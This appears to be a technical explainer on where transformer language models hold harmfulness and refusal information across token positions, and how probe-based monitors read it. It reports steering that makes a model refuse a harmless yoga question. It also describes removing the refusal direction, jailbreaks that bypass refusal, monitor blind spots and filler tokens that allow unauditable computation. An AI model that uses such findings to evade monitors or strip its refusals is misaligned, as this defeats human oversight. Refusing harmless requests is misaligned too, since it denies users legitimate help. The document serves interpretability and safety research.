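# Where transformers store safety-relevant information across token positions

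## How a transformer holds information at each token

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Almost all such models are transformers, which split text into short units called tokens and compute a separate vector (a long list of numbers) for each token they read or write. These vectors matter to AI safety because they can hold information that has not appeared in the model's output, for example that a request is harmful, that the model is about to refuse, or that its answer is already fixed. Some developers use small classifiers, called monitors, to flag dangerous requests from these vectors as the model runs. A prompt of a thousand tokens yields a thousand vectors at each stage of processing, and a monitor may use all of them or only one, so what it can catch depends on which tokens' vectors hold the relevant information.

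### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Many tokens are whole words, but the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits rarer words into pieces. According to *Key Concepts*, a documentation page for Alibaba's Qwen models, "tokenization" becomes "token" and "ization", and one token covers three to four characters of English as a rule of thumb. The vocabulary also includes control tokens, which mark structure, such as the end of a speaker's turn, instead of representing ordinary text.

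A token's place in the sequence is its position. At each position, the model starts with a vector for the token, and each layer in turn computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. The hidden states form a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer around this grid for Google's small model Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. In that model, an eleven-token prompt produces 374 hidden states, which together contain nearly a million numbers.

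Each layer has two parts. One is a small network, the multilayer perceptron, which works on a single position at a time. The other is attention, and only attention moves information between positions. It turns the hidden state at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at each position j that i may read, converts the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

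update at i = Σ a(i,j) · v(j), over all j ≤ i, where a(i,j) is proportional to exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Another linear map carries the result back into the residual stream. A layer runs many of these attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. If a head at position i gives position j a weight near zero, almost nothing from j reaches i through that head, whatever j holds.

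The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole input, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this makes it the natural place for any computation that needs the whole input. The mask also means that earlier hidden states don't change when more text is added. For example, the vectors over "What is the capital of" are the same whether the next word is "France" or "Japan".

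Nothing at earlier positions changes, so the model can store their keys and values instead of recomputing them. This store is the KV cache, and each layer has its own, as Hugging Face's *Caching* guide explains. A chat model first fills the cache by processing the whole prompt at once, in a prompt pass that papers often call prefill. It then generates one token at a time. In an example from Raschka, a writer on machine learning, the prompt is "Time flies". The prompt pass stores keys and values for both tokens, and the model uses the vector at the last one to predict "fast". The next step runs only "fast" through the layers, which compare that token's queries with the cached keys.

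Apart from the words the model has already written, the cache is the only channel from an earlier hidden state to a later position, and it carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 20 at a later position uses keys and values computed from what the layers below 20 had built up at earlier positions. What the last layer adds at an earlier position can affect only the prediction at that position, though an outside observer can also read it. The model makes a prediction at every position, but within a prompt it uses only the last one. Newcomers at a workshop run by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues were confused that the model predicts at every position (*PatchLens*, 2026).

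### A numbered example prompt

A transformer processes a chat as one sequence of tokens. A chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens and role names, marks where each turn begins and ends. The layout below shows a question from Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation in a simplified template.

| Position | Token | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | user marker | opens the user's turn |
| 2 | What | user's text |
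| 3 | is | user's text |
| 4 | the | user's text |
| 5 | capital | user's text |
| 6 | of | user's text |
| 7 | France | user's text |
| 8 | ? | last instruction token |
| 9 | end marker | closes the user's turn |
| 10 | assistant header | opens the assistant's turn |
| 11 | line break | final prompt token |

Position 8 is the last instruction token, where the user's text ends. Position 11 is the final prompt token, and the model uses the hidden state there to predict the first word of the answer, which then occupies position 12. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two positions. *COSMIC* (2025), a paper on refusal, calls the tokens at positions 9 to 11 post-instruction tokens. These tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so any difference in their hidden states between two prompts must come from earlier positions through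 attention.

Real templates vary. Llama 3.1 uses three tokens for the assistant header: an opening marker, the word "assistant" and a closing marker. Mistral-7B-Instruct has no assistant header, and its prompts end on the marker that closes the user's message, as the examples in Hugging Face's *Chat templates* show. A finding about "the final prompt token" therefore concerns different tokens in different models. Developers can also write the opening words of the answer, from position 12 on, and have the model continue from there. This is called a prefilled response, and it is unrelated to "prefill", which is another name for the prompt pass.

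### Tools for reading hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to detect a property. The linear kind computes

score = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w a learned vector of the same length and b a constant. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records h at a chosen layer and position, and fits w and b so that the harmful prompts score higher. If the probe is to cover several positions, a pooling rule has to reduce them to one score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried the last token alone, the mean, the maximum and a weighted average. Probes are cheap because the model computes the hidden states anyway, which is the main reason Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*,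 give for preferring them to a second language model as a monitor.

A simpler method, difference of means, needs no fitting. It takes the average hidden state over one class of prompts and subtracts the average over the other. Projecting a new hidden state onto the resulting direction, μ₊ − μ₋, gives a score. *COSMIC* computes such a direction at each of the last five prompt positions and at every layer, then chooses among them.

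A monitor flags a case when its score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless if only a few false positives are acceptable. For example, if 5 of 100 harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt and the other 95 score below every one, the AUROC is 0.95, but the monitor detects nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many papers, including Tyagi and Heimersheim's, therefore also report the detection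 rate (or recall) at a fixed false-positive rate.

The logit lens requires no labelled examples. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each word in the vocabulary. The lens applies that step to the hidden state at an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring words. Lincroft and colleagues caution that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never show up as a top-ranked word.

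### Tools for changing them

In steering, a researcher adds a direction v to a hidden state, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the output shifts. Zero ablation replaces a hidden state or one component's contribution with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zeros have no special meaning in the network. An average taken over a dataset is a slightly better replacement. With either replacement, the model may break because its input has become abnormal, not because it has lost the information under study.

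Some researchers prefer activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing the hidden state at one layer and one position with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that hidden state carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats this for each layer and position. A patch can only reveal what differs between the prompts. Both prompts here are about a location, so patching doesn't reveal which parts of the model handle the fact that the question is about a place.

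The token positions that hold a piece of information vary by layer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of Russia and replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan. Replacing the state at layer 21 or earlier made the model answer Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the model still answered Moscow, because later positions already held the information needed for the answer.

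### Four meanings of "stored at a position"

Papers use words like "stored" and "encoded" for at least four different findings. Information is *decodable* at a position if an observer can recover it from the hidden state there. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes decodability as "a property of a reader" and treats whether the model's behaviour depends on the information as a separate question. A hidden state is *necessary* for a behaviour if replacing it with one from a contrasting run breaks the behaviour, and *sufficient* if inserting it into the contrasting run produces the behaviour. Both tests replace the whole vector. Information is *causally used* at a position if altering only that information in the hidden state changes the output.

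A small invented model shows how these come apart. It reads the example prompt, with France or some other country at position 7, and has to say whether the country is in Europe. It keeps one number per position: +1 for yes, −1 for no. The number first appears at position 7, and attention copies it to position 9, the end marker. A later layer at position 11 then computes

r = a·x₇ + b·x₉

and the model answers "yes" if r exceeds a threshold t.

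When a = 1, b = 0 and t = 0, a probe at position 9 recovers the fact every time, but the model never uses it there. Changing x₉ from +1 to −1 leaves r at 1·1 + 0·(−1) = 1, so the answer stays "yes". Changing x₇ instead makes r = −1, which flips the answer.

Now let a = b = ½ and t = −½. With France, r = 1, and corrupting one of the two positions lowers r to 0, which is still above the threshold, so neither position is necessary. With Japan, r = −1, and inserting +1 at either position raises r to 0 and changes the answer to "yes", so each is sufficient. If t is +½ instead, each position is necessary and neither is sufficient, because corrupting either one changes the answer for France, while inserting +1 at only one doesn't change the answer for Japan. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements OR gates and AND gates and note that real models contain both. Some models have backup components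 that compensate when researchers disable the usual one, and one study they cite found that the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If patching a single position changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores that position.

Within a single hidden state, a probe may also read a fact along a direction that has no effect on the output because no later component responds to it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem with patching only one direction. That direction can combine two unrelated ones, one that tracks the fact but has no effect and another that affects the output. The patch then changes the output as intended, although the model does not normally use the combined direction to represent the fact.

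Measurements on real models show the same separation. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", along with similar prompts for other cities. With a refined version of the logit lens, they could read "Texas" at the Dallas token from about layer 7 and at the last token from layer 23. Replacing the state in the model's representation at the city token, such as Texas, with another state made the model name the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same swap at the last token did so in at most 8%. But copying the entire hidden state at the last token from a prompt about another city did change the answer, from layer 25 on. The answer therefore depended on the last token's hidden state as a whole, but hardly on the readable "Texas" in it. Ma and Rui report a similar split in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), where most models held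 a decodable rhyme at a line break without using it.

Even at one position, a probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth and falsehood at the final prompt token of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the hidden state into thousands of more specific features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most were also among those the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

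### What a monitor needs

A monitor can rely on information that the model does not causally use. If a harmful request leaves a reliable trace at position 9, a probe there can detect the request even if the model never uses that trace. Causal use still matters because information that drives the model's behaviour is harder to remove without changing that behaviour. An unused copy may disappear after further training or a change of wording, with no effect on behaviour. This argument has not yet been backed by measurement, but it is a reason to distinguish evidence that a probe can read information from evidence that the model uses it.

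A monitor needs the information to be present at the positions it reads, in a form it can detect, and neither is guaranteed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes at the final prompt token to tell test prompts from ordinary use. In five of six models, the probes worked best in the middle to late layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, they were near chance in all but the first few layers, so the paper also reports an average over all prompt tokens for that model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes at several positions. The best reached a median AUROC of 0.661 at the assistant header and 0.609 at the start of the model's reasoning. Further into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the four benchmarks. Four directions derived from contrasting sets of prompts had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56 even at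 the header. Monitors commonly read only the final prompt token, which takes little compute, but this works only if the relevant information has reached that token by the time the model starts to answer.

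## What the architecture allows a single position to hold

The final prompt token can attend to the whole prompt, but the architecture does not require the model to collect everything there. The hidden state at that position has a fixed size, and training shapes it largely to predict the next token. Later tokens can retrieve information missing from that state by attending to earlier positions through the KV cache.

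### One vector of fixed size

Recurrent networks, an older design, have no such cache. They read a text one token at a time and keep a single state, which they overwrite at each step. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) points out that, to predict as well as possible, a recurrent network must therefore keep in that state all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. Researchers call a vector that holds this information a belief state. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) defines it as a vector from which one could sample the rest of the text with the right probabilities, without rereading the earlier text.

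Because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, it has "no inherent pressure" to compress the history into one summary, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *The Belief State Transformer* found that ordinary next-token training did not produce a compact belief state. To produce one, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the model to predict its own next hidden state.

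When a user asks for instructions to build a weapon, a refusal and a compliant answer usually begin with different words, so the final prompt token needs information that separates them. The type of weapon matters only later in the answer, and the tokens there can get it by attending to the user's request. The final prompt token may also hold the weapon type, but predicting the first word doesn't require it.

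The size of the vector sets a looser limit. A hidden state in Gemma-3-4B-it has 2,560 numbers, which come to 40,960 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of about 260,000 takes 18 bits, so one hidden state could encode at most about 2,275 arbitrary tokens. This limit grows in proportion to the number of positions. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) uses this in a training method where written reasoning can influence the answer only through the hidden states at a few special tokens, so the number of those tokens caps how much information gets through.

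A vector can lose information well before it reaches its capacity. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that some distinct inputs produce arbitrarily close final-token vectors, and that low-precision number formats make this worse. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens and the value at one of them changes from 0 to 1, the average moves by only 0.001. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding can erase the change. If the head puts most of its weight on that token, the change survives.

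*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, and that training preserves this property. This is compatible with the previous result, though the two appear to conflict, because two vectors can differ by less than a number format can express. Even when the difference survives rounding, a linear probe may not be able to detect harmfulness from it.

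The model also uses each hidden state both to predict the next token and to supply keys and values to later positions. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two functions compete. They inserted an extra token after every input token, made all predictions at the extra tokens, and discarded the extra tokens' keys and values after 64 steps. At every size from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this model predicted new text better than a standard transformer. Its advantage in loss (the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) grew from 0.042 to 0.068. Two variants with the same extra computation improved less because they didn't separate the functions. Sharing one vector between the two functions therefore makes prediction worse, at least in models of this size.

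### Paths through layers and positions

Attention passes information only to later positions and higher layers, so a value that first appears at layer l and position i can affect only higher layers, at position i or later.

Suppose a 30-layer model first forms a signal of harmfulness at layer 28 of position 8, the question mark in the example prompt. The final prompt token, at position 11, can pick up this signal at layer 29 or 30. If the signal forms only at layer 30, later positions would have to compute it again from what the lower layers hold. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) described this as a basic weakness of the design, since the model processes each token without using the highest-level representations it has already computed for past tokens.

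Information in higher layers can return to lower layers only through the token the model writes, which enters the next position at the bottom of the grid. In the example above, that token carries at most 18 bits, compared with 40,960 for a hidden state.

### Extra tokens add room but not depth

Moving information to another position takes a layer, so a chain of attention steps in which each depends on the last can't be longer than the number of layers. Adding tokens to the prompt doesn't raise this limit, but it lets the model do more in parallel.

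*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) illustrates this with a problem called 3SUM. Given a list of two-digit entries, the model must decide whether any three add up to 00, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, the list might be A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27, followed by six dots. In the first layer, each dot attends to two entries and adds them. In the second, it checks whether the list contains the entry that would bring its sum to 00.

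| Dot | Entries | Sum after layer 1 | Entry needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 11 | 99 | no |
| 2 | A, C | 74 | 36 | no |
| 3 | A, D | 28 | 82 | no |
| 4 | B, C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| 5 | B, D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| 6 | C, D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

In the third layer, the answer position attends to the dots, finds a match and outputs "True". A list of 12 entries needs 66 dots but still only three layers. Without dots, the model would have to do the same computation in the positions it already has.

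Other tasks consist of steps that depend on each other. Suppose the prompt lists the arrows A→C, C→F, F→B and B→E, and the model has to follow four arrows from A. If each layer follows one arrow, a three-layer model only gets to B. Another position can't continue from there, because it could read B only in a fourth layer. If dots follow the list, the model can use their positions to merge arrows in parallel, for example into A→F and F→E. By repeating this, L layers can cover up to 2^L arrows. This method also fails on longer chains, and complexity theorists conjecture that no method with a fixed number of layers can handle chains of every length.

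A model can get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result, because the written token becomes a new input that passes through every layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes this as the only way for a transformer to gain depth. In its tests, reasoning models fell back to baseline accuracy when they had to answer without their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer.

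This matters for oversight because long serial reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculated an upper bound of 21,235 for Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B at a length of 256,000 tokens. The figure counts elementary operations, many of which occur in each layer, and does not measure how much hidden reasoning the model actually does.

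### Theorems on padding and pause tokens

Complexity theory makes these limits precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a given number of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is in TC0 but not in AC0.

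The main theorems in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) concern transformers whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. London and Kanade first consider the case where the precision (the number of bits in each number) is also fixed and the width of the vectors grows as log n. With polynomially many pause tokens, their term for filler tokens, these transformers can compute all the problems in AC0 and no others. The proof assigns a pause token to every gate and wire of an AC0 circuit and uses two transformer layers to simulate each circuit layer.

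Without pause tokens, the same transformers can compute only some of the problems in AC0, because a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can simulate any of them and some AC0 problems need larger circuits. This proof allows the model's weights to differ arbitrarily from one input length to the next. When a simple procedure must generate the weights, London and Kanade prove a gap only for models of the same fixed depth, and only with more than polynomially many pause tokens.

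If the precision grows as log n, transformers with pause tokens can compute exactly the functions in TC0. London and Kanade could not prove that the pause tokens are necessary in this case, because too little is known about which problems require large TC0 circuits.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, also arrive at TC0. For an input of n tokens, their transformers have log n precision and use idealized attention, in which each head attends only to the positions with the highest score and weights ties equally. They write a problem as a logical formula and use n^k filler tokens as storage, one for each way of assigning input positions to the formula's k variables. With three variables and 100 input tokens, that takes a million filler tokens. Adding more filler never takes the model beyond TC0, but repeating a block of layers more times for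 longer inputs does, if standard conjectures hold, because it adds depth.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) showed that these results hardly depend on the type of attention or the width of the vectors. Each position needs only on the order of log n bits, about enough to number the positions, or 20 bits for a million tokens. With enough filler, a transformer can therefore solve any problem in TC0 even though no single position holds much of the intermediate computation. Only the answer, which may be a single bit, has to reach the last position. Svete and colleagues conjecture that transformers without filler cannot solve every problem in these classes.

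Like filler tokens, the chat-template tokens after the user's text can each attend to all of it and add no content of their own. A template with three such tokens gives the model three positions where it can process the whole request, instead of one. The theorems don't show whether so few tokens make a difference.

Researchers disagree about how much filler matters for safety. Pfau and colleagues warn that filler tokens could let models do computations that nobody can audit from the text. London and Kanade consider the risk limited, because filler helps only with parallel problems and training data mostly shows step-by-step reasoning. But the parallel problems in TC0 include sorting, multiplication and division, and recognizing a harmful request may not take a long chain of steps either.

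### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A position can hold information that later tokens use, and it can get there for different reasons. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even if it does nothing for the next one. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later. Ordinary training can produce both. Later predictions depend on earlier hidden states through attention, so training on the error at a later position also adjusts the computation at earlier ones.

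*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses "myopic" training, in which the model can still read earlier hidden states but is not trained to compute them in ways that reduce errors at later positions. If a myopic model performs as well as a normal one, then the features each position computes for its own prediction, or "breadcrumbs", are enough for later positions to use.

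They first tried an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model receives a random number x at each position and sometimes has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Normally trained models computed sin(10x) as soon as each number arrived, although the value was useless at that position. They did so even when they had to output the sum only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the values were never needed. The normally trained models had losses below 0.1, while myopic models had losses of 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

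On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier hidden states thus came from breadcrumbs. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the models had few later tokens to prepare for.

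*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a larger gap. Small models trained on children's stories reached a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes could read parts of speech and other syntax about equally well in both, so the benefit of pre-caching came from something other than syntax.

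Rofin and colleagues describe another cause, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at others. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, probes could read the state of squares that had no effect on the next legal move, though less accurately than that of squares that did. They traced this to both pre-caching and circuit sharing.

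Pre-caching does not seem to be the main reason upcoming words are readable from a hidden state. Rofin and colleagues removed individual features in Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on later tokens with the effect on the next one. Features that mattered mostly for later tokens contributed less to a linear predictor of upcoming words, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. How far ahead the information extends also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), hidden states held information mainly about the next few tokens when the model generated text from an artificial grammar, but about tokens much further ahead in a path-finding task.

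These causes suggest monitoring different positions. A breadcrumb should appear at positions where it affects the next word, which for a refusal include the final prompt token. Pre-cached information can be stored at any position before the model uses it, and it need not resemble any word the model is about to write.

### Possible and learned computations

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. When London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on parity, none beat chance at any length, with or without pause tokens, until the training included labels for intermediate results. The theorems also describe inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a fixed size and far more than log n bits at each position. A model could therefore gather a sign of harmful intent at the final prompt token, leave it at the user's words, or keep copies in both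 places. The architecture permits all three, so only measurements on trained models can show which occur.

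## Probing studies of harmfulness and refusal near the end of a prompt

Most probing studies of harmful requests examine the last few tokens of the prompt, between the end of the user's text and the start of the answer. They build on a 2024 result about refusal.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer and every template token after the user's text, they took the difference between the two sets' mean activations as a candidate direction. They then tested the candidates on 32 further prompts of each kind and kept the one that worked best. Removing the chosen direction had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse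 harmless ones, and other behaviour had to change as little as possible.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that all 13 models it tested had a single direction in their activations that controls refusal. After this direction was removed, Llama 3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a president that it had previously refused to write. When the direction was added to Gemma 7B's activations, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous".

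The direction came from a template token, but this doesn't show that the model uses it there, because Arditi and colleagues intervened at every position. They removed the direction at all layers and added it at one. The most useful position also differs between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the refusal direction at the final prompt token in Qwen3-8B, but at the marker that closes the user's turn, five tokens from the end, in Llama-3.1-8B.

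There may also be more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. However, steering with any of the directions had much the same effect.

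A more basic problem is that it is unclear what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two sets could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or both.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues studied harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused. They checked whether the hidden states of these prompts were closer to the cluster for refused harmful prompts or the cluster for accepted harmless prompts. They did this at the last instruction token and at the final prompt token.

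| Prompts | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the final prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | harmful, refused | harmless, accepted |
| Harmless, refused | harmless, accepted | harmful, refused |

Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last instruction token (position 8 in the example prompt) and the final prompt token (position 11) because their models refused much less often when the template tokens were missing. Hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last instruction token, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the final prompt token. Both positions can attend to the whole request, so the difference comes from what the model computes at each. They also checked neighbouring positions and found grouping by harmfulness only at the last instruction token.

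The same measurements suggest that some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, can prevent refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. On jailbreak prompts, hidden states at the final prompt token were mostly on the "accepted" side, but for some prompts the state at the last instruction token was still clearly on the "harmful" side.

Zhao and colleagues worked with three model families, Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison on 15 models from four developers, with a stricter test. It uses the fact that models disagree about which prompts to refuse. For two models A and B, take only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which a score computed from A's hidden states picks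 out the prompts A refused, and π(B) the same for B. The statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores depend only on the prompt, and in the same way, they rank these prompts identically. Then if π(A) is 0.7, for example, π(B) must be 0.3, and Π is 0. If each score perfectly follows its own model's decisions, Π is 1.

Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the final prompt token for a score that measures closeness to the harmful cluster. The probability that the model's reply begins with a typical refusal word, taken directly from the model's output, reached 0.45. The final prompt token therefore carries the individual model's decision, while the last instruction token carries little of it.

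One test prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and the score flagged it only at the last instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the score flagged it only at the final prompt token.

The split also depends on the layer and the training labels. In roughly the first 40% of layers, the final prompt token was as independent of the model's refusal decision as the last instruction token. Its link to the decision appeared at 40 to 50% of the depth and strengthened towards the last layers. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes at the final prompt token on at least 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples, the probes followed the refusal decision about as little as probes at the last instruction token. The final prompt token therefore also contains information about harmfulness, but a simple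 difference of means there mostly reflects the coming refusal.

### Steering and the reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference of means at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 (an angle of 84 degrees). Yet adding either direction to the model's activations on a harmless prompt makes it refuse, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the two.

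The reply-inversion test is designed so that the harmfulness and refusal directions can produce opposite answers. The prompt describes what a user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
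| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly triggers words of refusal.

A reader of their summary objected to the use of "refusal" here. The refusal rate in the earlier steering experiments was the share of replies with phrases such as "Sorry", but in this test it was the share of "No" answers. The reader argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal, which would weaken the claim that it controls refusing. The authors confirmed that the plotted rate was the rate of "No". They replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly by triggering refusal words, which depend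 on the context. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

The objection matters most for harmless requests. The model already answers "No" to these, and the refusal direction promotes words like "No", so an unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same. Harmful requests are more informative because the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which suggests that it promotes negative words whatever the request. The evidence on the harmfulness direction is stronger. That direction causes refusals in ordinary prompts but pushes the answer towards "Certainly" in this prompt, so it can't simply be promoting refusal words.

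### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding into a monitor called Latent Guard. It compares the hidden state h at the last instruction token with μ₊, the average over refused harmful prompts, and μ₋, the average over accepted harmless ones:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

It flags the prompt if the score is zero or higher. The original recipe needs only 100 prompts of each kind.

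Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on prompts that had jailbroken the model, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. The two differed most on persuasion prompts, which surround a harmful request with an argument for answering it. On the persuasion prompts that worked against Qwen2, they report an accuracy of 75% for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. All these prompts are harmful, so the figures are detection rates and don't account for false alarms. The harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

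Latent Guard did much worse in the tests by Mishra and colleagues, which used 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful prompts used slang, technical language or a persuasive argument, and the harmless ones used alarming words or jailbreak-style wrapping. Latent Guard's median AUROC over the 15 models was 0.62, and training it on 2,000 examples of each kind raised this only to 0.65. A classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt reached 0.75 with the same examples, and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.81. With its threshold set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32%.

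Llama Guard 3 also scored higher on persuasion prompts, by 0.12 in AUROC, reversing the earlier ranking. Zhao and colleagues compared the monitors at their fixed thresholds, using only prompts that had already jailbroken the model, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on any one threshold. A classifier can rank persuasion prompts above most harmless ones and still miss them at its default threshold. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that Latent Guard is better at detecting persuasion prompts in general.

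### Two pooling rules, two directions

All these results depend on how the researcher reduces a prompt to one vector. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared two methods in four small chat models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. One takes the hidden state at the final prompt token, as in the work on refusal. The other, max pooling, takes the highest value in each dimension across all the content tokens, so the vectors (3, −1) and (0, 5) become (3, 5).

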